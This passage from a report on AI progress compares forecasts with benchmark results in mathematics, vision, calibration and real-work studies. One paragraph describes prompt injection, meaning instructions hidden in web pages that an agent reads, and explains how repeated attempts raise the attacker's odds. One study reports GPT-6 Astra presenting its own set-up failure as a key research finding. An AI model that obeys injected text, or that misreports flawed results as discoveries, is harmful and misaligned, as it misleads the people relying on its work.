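Forecasts improved once people had seen that jump. In July 2022, Steinhardt published a forecast for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result was at the 41st percentile of that forecast, slightly below the median, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did about equally well, but Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

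### Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, compared forecasts in November 2021. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the final terms of their bet. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI system built before the contest would win gold at any IMO from 2022 to 2025 under time limits like the students'. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6.

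Two experimental systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano conceded. All the gold-level systems failed on problem 6 that year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had agreed to score the result in bits, using the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Because AI did win gold, Yudkowsky earned log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08), or 1 bit. Someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight of Christiano's. If AI had not won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about 0.13 bits. Both had considered gold unlikely, so the result is better evidence that gold was hard to foresee than that Yudkowsky understood AI progress. Christiano had warned in advance that the forecast was mostly an intuition about an unfamiliar field, with almost no trend to extrapolate.

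Some people were less doubtful. One commenter on Christiano's post gave 30%, and another had placed bets that lowered a play-money market on the question from 58% to 40%. Christiano guessed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who are generalists with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that followed.

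| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score in 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best MMLU score in 2024 | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score in 2024 on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the superforecasters and the AI experts underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Minerva appeared during the first round of forecasts, and many superforecasters seem to have missed it. In that round, they gave a MATH score above 55% in 2024 only a 5% chance, although Minerva had already scored 50%. They raised their forecasts substantially in the final round. The AI experts' final median forecast was 80%, well below o1's 94.8%.

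Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Over all 38 questions settled so far, the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and for AI that optimism happened to be right.

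Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Neither rule could have predicted a jump like Minerva's, but the Forecasting Research Institute notes that they did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

### FrontierMath and other tests in 2025

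*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people forecast what the best AI scores would be at the end of 2025. Most respondents came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Half of all respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results.

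| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (1 = human reference) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55%, then 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
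| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right because two errors cancelled out. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the results also guessed too high, predicting in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by December.

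Respondents judged their own uncertainty about the benchmarks fairly well. Their 80% ranges contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the test, but only 58% of the time for revenue, partly because the revenue figure they started from was several months old.

Longer-range forecasts about mathematics were less accurate. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report on a new panel of over 300 experts, found that 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Epoch declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026. The experts also gave AI a 20% chance by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040, of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations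 of fluid flow, the same month that Epoch made its announcement.

### ARC

Few people recorded dated forecasts for ARC. Only four answered Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*, which asked about the original ARC test. Their median forecast was July 2026, and they gave a 25% chance that an AI would reach 85% before late June 2025. The question resolved on 20 December 2024, with o3-preview's result.

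Forecasters were too optimistic about ARC's offline contest in the same period. In mid-December 2024, forecasters on Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* put the chance at 49%. Nobody claimed the prize, though some of the error is explained by ARC Prize having moved the contest to the harder ARC-AGI-2. By the second half of 2025, forecasters had a better sense of that test. The 17 people who answered Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) gave a 54% chance to a winning score between 20% and 30%, and the winner scored 24%.

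ARC Prize predicted that AI systems would continue to need more actions than people to solve ARC-AGI-3's games. It gave no number or date, and GPT-6 Astra's results contradicted the prediction within six months. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that has worked out how a game functions plays it about as efficiently as a person. Brute-force programs still need far more moves. ARC Prize was right that models were poor at these games, but it assumed that efficiency would improve more slowly than success, and the two improved together.

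### Forecasts that were too optimistic

The clearest numerical overestimates were in software engineering. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from early 2025, predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The project's staff's worst misses in the AI Digest survey were also overestimates, on SWE-bench and RE-Bench, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

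According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who came third in that survey, had overestimated AI performance on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. In December 2024, Elon Musk made a much bolder prediction, that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which it did not do.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found that most of the predictions it collected about 2025 had overestimated AI, though it warns that people who publish striking near-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI. A 2023 review published by Open Philanthropy cites an analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI that had resolved by mid-2021, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

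Forecasts about robots are harder to score so far. The expert panel's median forecast is that driverless cars will provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one forecaster predicts 2.2%, assuming the share will roughly double each year.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are especially useful because they cover very different abilities. In January, Cotra named five tasks that AI systems had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports how the forecasts stood on 13 August.

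| Area | Task given 80% | Position in August | Task given 20% | Position in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
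| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 IMO problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The last entry is ambiguous because AI systems had solved real open questions but might not have been able to write up the work well enough without help. Organising a party seems to consist of steps that models can already do, yet Cotra knew of no documented case of a model doing the whole job. For the wedding, Cotra expected poor reliability and judgement to be serious obstacles.

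### Speed in general or particular abilities

Forecasters misjudged both the overall pace of progress and which abilities would improve, but they were more wrong about which abilities. In the 2021 contest, results beat the forecasts by an average of 11.6 points, or 3 points if MATH is excluded. In the 2025 survey, results on the four benchmarks scored in percentages were 6.6 points above forecast on average, but individual forecasts ranged from 7 points too high on software repair to 20 points too low on hacking. The four AI results reported from the 2022 tournament can't be used to separate the two kinds of error, because they all concern mathematics or language.

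Forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in 2021, in 2022, in the weeks before o3, and again in 2025 when forecasting for 2030. In August 2026 Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones overall 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. Cotra had chosen the milestone tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI, so 30% to 50% may overstate the general speed-up.

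A good record on short-range questions does not show who is right in longer-range disputes. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely people thought a catastrophe was.

Forecasters did best when a score had already begun to move, as with MATH after Minerva. Before that, forecasts of a modest rise were often wrong because the score either barely changed or jumped. On 30 June 2022, the best MATH score was going to be about 50% if Google released Minerva that day and about 7% if it didn't, so the forecast of 12.7% matched neither outcome. For a test on which AI still scores near zero, a forecast that gives substantial weight to both no progress and a very large jump fits this record better than one centred on a small improvement.

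## Test results on weak spots that persisted

Some weak spots documented by 2025 outlasted those in contest mathematics and ARC puzzles. Most involve reading images, getting an answer right every time, or recognising a wrong answer. Several shrank a lot during 2026, so failures from 2025 are a poor guide to what current models get wrong.

As before, a weak spot counts as closed if the best system has reached the human level on new test items. In this section, it counts as narrowed if at least half of the original gap has gone, and open if more than half remains. If there is no human score, the gap is the distance from a perfect score.

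### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent broad test of simple tasks comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026). It has 544 new questions, modelled on mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. About 58% of the questions come with an image, and models have to answer without tools.

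The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names, word order or layout but need the same skill. Every model answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of attempts that were right. The stricter family score is the chance that 16 attempts, four at each question in a family, are all right.

If a model gets *c* of its six attempts at a question right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

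C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. With six right answers this is 1, and with five it is 5 ÷ 15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family score. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right therefore has an ordinary score of 96% on that family but a family score of only 33%.

| Model | One attempt | Family score | Family score, vision only |
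|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts, but their family scores averaged only 86%.

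Four people tried each original question with pen and paper. They were right 90.8% of the time and typically took about a minute. Twelve of the 18 models were more accurate on a single attempt, so by this measure the weak spot has closed. The comparison favors people, because the team kept only questions that at least three of the four people had solved and that some earlier model had failed.

The study did not ask people to answer all four versions four times each, so there is no human family score. That score could not have been above 90.8%, because anyone who gets the original question wrong fails the family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly higher, at 92.4%, with a margin of error of about four points. The best model is probably at least as consistent as the people in the study, although a careful person with a calculator might do better than they did. The model still falls short of 100%,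 which matters for automated work in which nobody checks each answer.

### Which simple questions models still fail

On average, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half came from questions it got right only some of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has almost no failures of the second kind. It would solve 97.9% of the questions at least once in four attempts and 97.5% in all four, so repeating a question hardly ever changes whether it is right.

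Rewording a question can still change the result. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four variants, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Models from different companies often failed the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models missed the same one. That variant accounted for 78 failed attempts, and the other three accounted for 11 combined. In 8% of wrong attempts, the model either answered the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise.

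Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models mainly misjudged a position, direction or path (31%) or miscounted objects (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, but a second model from another company attributed almost the same share to perception. In 173 of the 303 counting failures, the answer was off by only one or had only one wrong element.

Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on the family of mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Across all 18 models, more reasoning added an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict rules about the form of the answer but only 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62.1%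 to 47.9%.

Newer models have nevertheless improved at vision. At the highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's best score on vision questions rose from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra in September to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The questions that are hard for people also differ from those that are hard for models. On the full set of candidate questions, people scored highest on vision (84%) and lowest on mathematics and rule-following (76%). On the questions that made it into the test, models scored lowest on vision (83%) and highest on mathematics and rule-following (98%). Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. How easy a question feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will get it right.

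### Clocks and gauges

Reading a clock became a popular example of a simple thing AI can't do after Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025. The benchmark tests whether models can tell the time from pictures of 180 analogue clock faces. In the original results, given by Illingworth (2026) in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, five people read 89.1% of the clocks correctly, while the best of 11 models read 13.3%. The typical human mistake was three minutes, and the best model's was an hour.

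A year later, the clock-reading example is out of date. The top AI score had reached 50.1% by April 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Illingworth reports 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol in September. People now score 90.7%. About two thirds of the original gap between AI and people has closed. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the rise, because the test's designer keeps the full set of clocks private.

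Reasoning training did not seem to help at first. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, an earlier version of the leaderboard, lists scores of 39.4% for the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and 14.4% for its reasoning version. GPT-5 scored 32.8% as a chat model and 11.1% with high reasoning effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol later took first place at its maximum reasoning setting.

The very low scores in 2025 were also partly due to a hard set of clocks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* notes that GPT-4o had scored 54.8% a year earlier on another set of tasks that included clocks and gauges.

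Models made some recurring errors when reading instruments. In an example from *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), the needle of an ammeter points to 20 amps and GPT-5 answers 26. Many models tended to say that a clock showed 10:10, whatever its hands showed, probably because clocks in advertisements usually show that time. Their other readings clustered at multiples of ten, and extra reasoning didn't remove the clusters. These results are over a year old and may not apply to current models.

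### Lines, mazes and implied meaning

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 388 questions of 22 types, all based on visual skills that people develop early in life. In a typical question, tangled lines run from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to work out which line ends where. Gemini 3 Pro followed the newspaper's line correctly but swapped the other two at a crossing.

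| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting objects along lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Counting stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Rotating patterns | 100% | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| All 22 types | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

On a 20-question version, Gemini 3 Pro outscored three-year-olds but scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. The weak spot clearly still existed in January 2026, when these results came out. The tested models are now about a year old, and newer ones do well on related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra has a family score of 90.1% on the spatial part of *Humanity's First Exam*, so the best models probably no longer fail two thirds of simple line puzzles.

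AI has already caught up with people on one demanding spatial task. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, an AI agent draws the floor plans of 50 apartments, working from about 20 photographs of each. Gemini 4 Carbon and people both scored 0.586, which is better than the 0 that random plans get but well below the 1 that perfect plans get.

The clearest remaining weak spot is inferring what a scene implies but does not show. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 522 questions about images and short videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone stops running after a bus. Three reviewers had to agree on every answer. Twenty people scored 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6% at its maximum reasoning setting. Without the images or videos, it scored 6.6%, so the answers are hard to guess.

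Guo and colleagues traced 53% of the failures to something visible that the model missed or misread, and 41% to something it failed to infer, such as a person's motive or what lay behind an obstacle. Faulty logic accounted for only 5%. The models were weakest on social questions, averaging 24.4% compared with 34.1% on the rest. Tools for manipulating the image helped somewhat but left most of the gap open.

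### Getting the same question right every time

Models are much less consistent on harder visual work than on the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests them on 161 questions about scientific images, and lets them run code and inspect the images closely. The score counts only the questions that a model gets right in all three of its runs. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November with 103 questions, or 64%, two more than GPT-6 Astra. This weak spot is still open, because even Gemini 4 Carbon got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once, and there is no human score for comparison.

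Using tools more often was not enough to make a model reliable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60% to GPT-6.1 Sol's 59%. Many models could solve a similar number of questions at least once in three runs, but the leaders solved them more consistently.

Unreliable answers are a nuisance in ordinary work, where Hong found that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. They are more dangerous when someone is trying to cause a failure, for example by hiding instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. Suppose an agent ignores such instructions 99% of the time and each try is independent. Someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so an agent with an excellent average score can still have a serious weakness.

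### Wrong answers given with confidence

To test how well models express uncertainty, researchers ask them to state their confidence in each answer, then compare that confidence with how often the answers are right. A model that states 90% confidence on every answer but gets only 45% right has a calibration error of 45 points.

Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions from early 2025, include this error along with accuracy. Most models had errors above 70 points in the early results. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these figures for four leading models on 1 May 2026.

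| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because calibration error falls automatically as accuracy rises. If a model always claims 90% confidence, going from 10% to 45% accuracy cuts its error from 80 points to 45 without the model getting better at judging its own answers. But accuracy doesn't fully determine the error, since Gemini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4 Pro and its calibration error was still 13 points higher. No human level exists for comparison, but errors this large mean that models were still badly overconfident on hard questions in May, so this weak spot counts as open.

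*Humanity's First Exam* provides more recent results on simple questions. When models answered incorrectly, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives in only 19% of cases. The rate was 39% for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Nobody checked how often the models hedged when they were right, so a higher rate could reflect either better judgement or a more cautious style.

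People also make confident mistakes of this kind. One discarded question was, roughly, which treaty ended an event that never happened, and three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty.

### Learning that lasts between sessions

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it loses anything it works out in one session unless it writes the lesson down and the harness shows it the note later. Continual-ARC found that either step can fail.

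Newer tests build this kind of memory into the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models control a simulated robot on ten household and industrial tasks. A model practises each task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so it can't succeed just by repeating its earlier movements.

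*Blueprint-Bench 2* also lets an agent carry a notepad from one apartment to the next. Gemini 4 Carbon matched people on that test, but a single overall score can't show how much the notes contributed. Measuring that would take a second run without the notepad, or a comparison between the first apartments and the last. Nobody has yet set a clear human level for learning across sessions, and the evidence is too thin to call this weak spot closed.

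### Pace compared with mathematics

The last column below uses the log odds of success, as in the earlier analysis of MATH, because some scores start near zero and others near the maximum.

| Test | Period | Change in score | Points per month | Log odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | May – Sep 2024 | 9.3% to 74.4% | 16 | 0.84 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 – Sep 2026 | 5% to 97.6% | 6.6 | 0.47 |
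| ClockBench | Sep 2025 – Sep 2026 | 13.3% to 66.7% | 4.5 | 0.21 |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | Jun – Sep 2026 | 34.5% to 53.6% | 6.4 | 0.26 |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, one attempt | Jul – Nov 2026 | 87.2% to 97.8% | 2.7 | 0.47 |

Clock reading improved about a quarter as fast as AIME did during its jump, and less than half as fast as FrontierMath Tier 4. It still improved more than twice as fast as MATH did before o1, at about 0.08 a month. Progress on the simple questions of *Humanity's First Exam* was as fast as on Tier 4. That row starts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not used to choose the questions, although an earlier OpenAI model was.

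The last two rows each compare only two models a few months apart, so their rates are rough. The Tier 4 figure also includes the effect of correcting faulty problems. Still, the visual weak spots lasted longer partly because they started to close later. A year after o1 was announced, the best model could read only about one clock in eight.

Most of the visual tasks that models still struggle with take people little time and no special training, and adults score around 90% or more on them. Letting models reason for longer has usually brought only small gains. Some of the tasks are easier to grade than others. A program can check whether a model read a clock correctly or found the end of a line, but grading an explanation of why someone stops chasing a bus takes a written standard and a judge. Overconfidence and failure to retain lessons are separate problems, because a model can answer a question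 correctly and still give a poor estimate of its chance of being right, or have to work the answer out again the next day.

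## Evidence from real work

A model can match people on a test and still be unable to do the job the test's designers had in mind. By late 2026, AI systems were beating skilled researchers on some well-specified tasks but still producing work that an ordinary employer would send back. Studies of real work use fewer tasks than most benchmarks because someone has to read the model's output, so a few tasks can decide the result.

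### Epoch AI's own staff tasks

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get AI agents to do Ho's job. They failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch then turned the exercise into a regular study. Epoch AI reports that in October it gave six models 11 tasks from its ordinary work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

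Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, grade a model's work on each task against a list of requirements that Epoch would expect an employee to meet. The score is the share of requirements met, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

In November Hong published results for six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

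No model passed any task, but Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. A study that removes the tasks models pass will tend to keep finding that they pass none. The average scores are more informative. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points between them and OpenAI's gained nothing.

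An index can hide such differences because it averages over many tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives separate index values for the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Three index points in one field seem too few to explain a 17-point gap on office work, so Epoch's tasks probably also require skills that the index barely measures.

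Some of the October failures were due to poor judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

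### Choosing experiments in TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, got what looks like the opposite result. They measured how well a model chooses experiments once someone else has chosen the problem. Each of their eight machine-learning tasks comes with a numerical score to improve, and a run goes as follows:

1. The model describes an experiment in words.
2. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 graphics processor and reports the result.
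3. The model interprets the result and designs the next experiment.
4. The run ends after 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts had the same budgets and the same coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

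The multiplier compares the computation that the best expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

This comparison is demanding in one respect, since it sets the model's average run against the best of several human attempts. But a multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean the final results were 2.3 times as good. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. The multipliers also varied enormously from task to task, so Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than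 in any one model's figure.

### Why the two results are compatible

| | Epoch's staff tasks | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Graphics, research plans, articles, data analysis | Improving machine-learning systems |
| Goal | Work that Epoch would accept from an employee | A higher number on a known scale |
| Feedback | No automatic score for the finished work | A score after each submission |
| Human level | The standard for staff | The best expert attempt on each task |
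| Grader | People | A program |
| Result | Share of requirements met | Computation needed for the same score |

A model could easily do well on tasks with a reliable score and badly on tasks without one. With a score, it can try something, see that it failed and try again. It has no similar way to find out that a chart is cluttered or that an article has missed the point.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The comparison with experts also put the model at a disadvantage, because they had worked with the score visible. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell by the same proportion, it would be about 1.1, which would put the model roughly level with experts who could see the score.

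The two studies agree on originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final submissions by how new their methods were. None of these, and none of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, contained a component missing from the existing literature. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% modified a known component. A model that relies on existing ideas therefore doesn't necessarily fall behind good researchers on a task of this size.

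Both studies also found models misreading their own results. The strongest experts in TasteVal first measured how much a score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token limit was similar, because it took a flaw in the set-up for a discovery.

Neither study shows the most these models can do. Jaffe and Sherburn put only limited effort into finding a better harness. When they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the estimate's range included no gain.

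### Choosing problems and inventing methods

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which is a large part of a researcher's job. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Human researchers would agree with those preferences an estimated 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time and random guessing would agree 50% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points, so its judgement may have been little better than chance.

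*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas chose to do. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were fairly good at finding the directions a field was working on but had more trouble turning a direction into the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. However, the comparison measures how well agents match human choices, so an agent would get no credit for a good idea that nobody else had.

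*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested invention more directly by asking leading models to find a training technique as useful as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. This standard is much higher than TasteVal's, because a published success comes from a whole field's attempts, most of which failed, whereas TasteVal's experts each had 40 hours on one processor. The test also covered only one technique, so a different paper might have given a very different percentage.

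### Freelance and specialist work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. In its first results, from October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. Two months later, the best score on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%. The two tests cover different work, but the contrast shows that a high score in one narrow area was a poor predictor of success across paid projects. Those agents are now more than a year old, so the 2.5% is a baseline that doesn't indicate how well current systems would do.

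For *GDPx*, a newer test of specialist work, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose 11 fields in which they expect AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law, finance and biology. The best model scored 12% when the test came out on 2 November. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but we can't tell how far the model is from human performance unless specialists attempt the same tasks.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November, despite poor results in software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on these 206 tasks but lost to it by 17 points on Epoch's. Which model is better at "real work" evidently depends on whose work the test samples. GDPx deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance, and none of these studies covers jobs done mainly in person.

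### Trials with software developers

Another approach is to measure how much faster people finish tasks with AI. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use it.

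*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that METR started in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

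Both results from the second trial are compatible with no effect, and METR (2026) considers them unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they left some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI.

This probably made AI look less useful than it was. For example, if developers held back a fifth of their tasks, and AI would have halved the time those took, a measured saving of 4% would mean a true saving of about 13%, assuming the held-back tasks were as long as the rest. METR thinks AI probably was speeding developers up by early 2026, but its data are only very weak evidence of how much. The first trial showed that developers' own estimates can be badly wrong, so those don't settle the question either.

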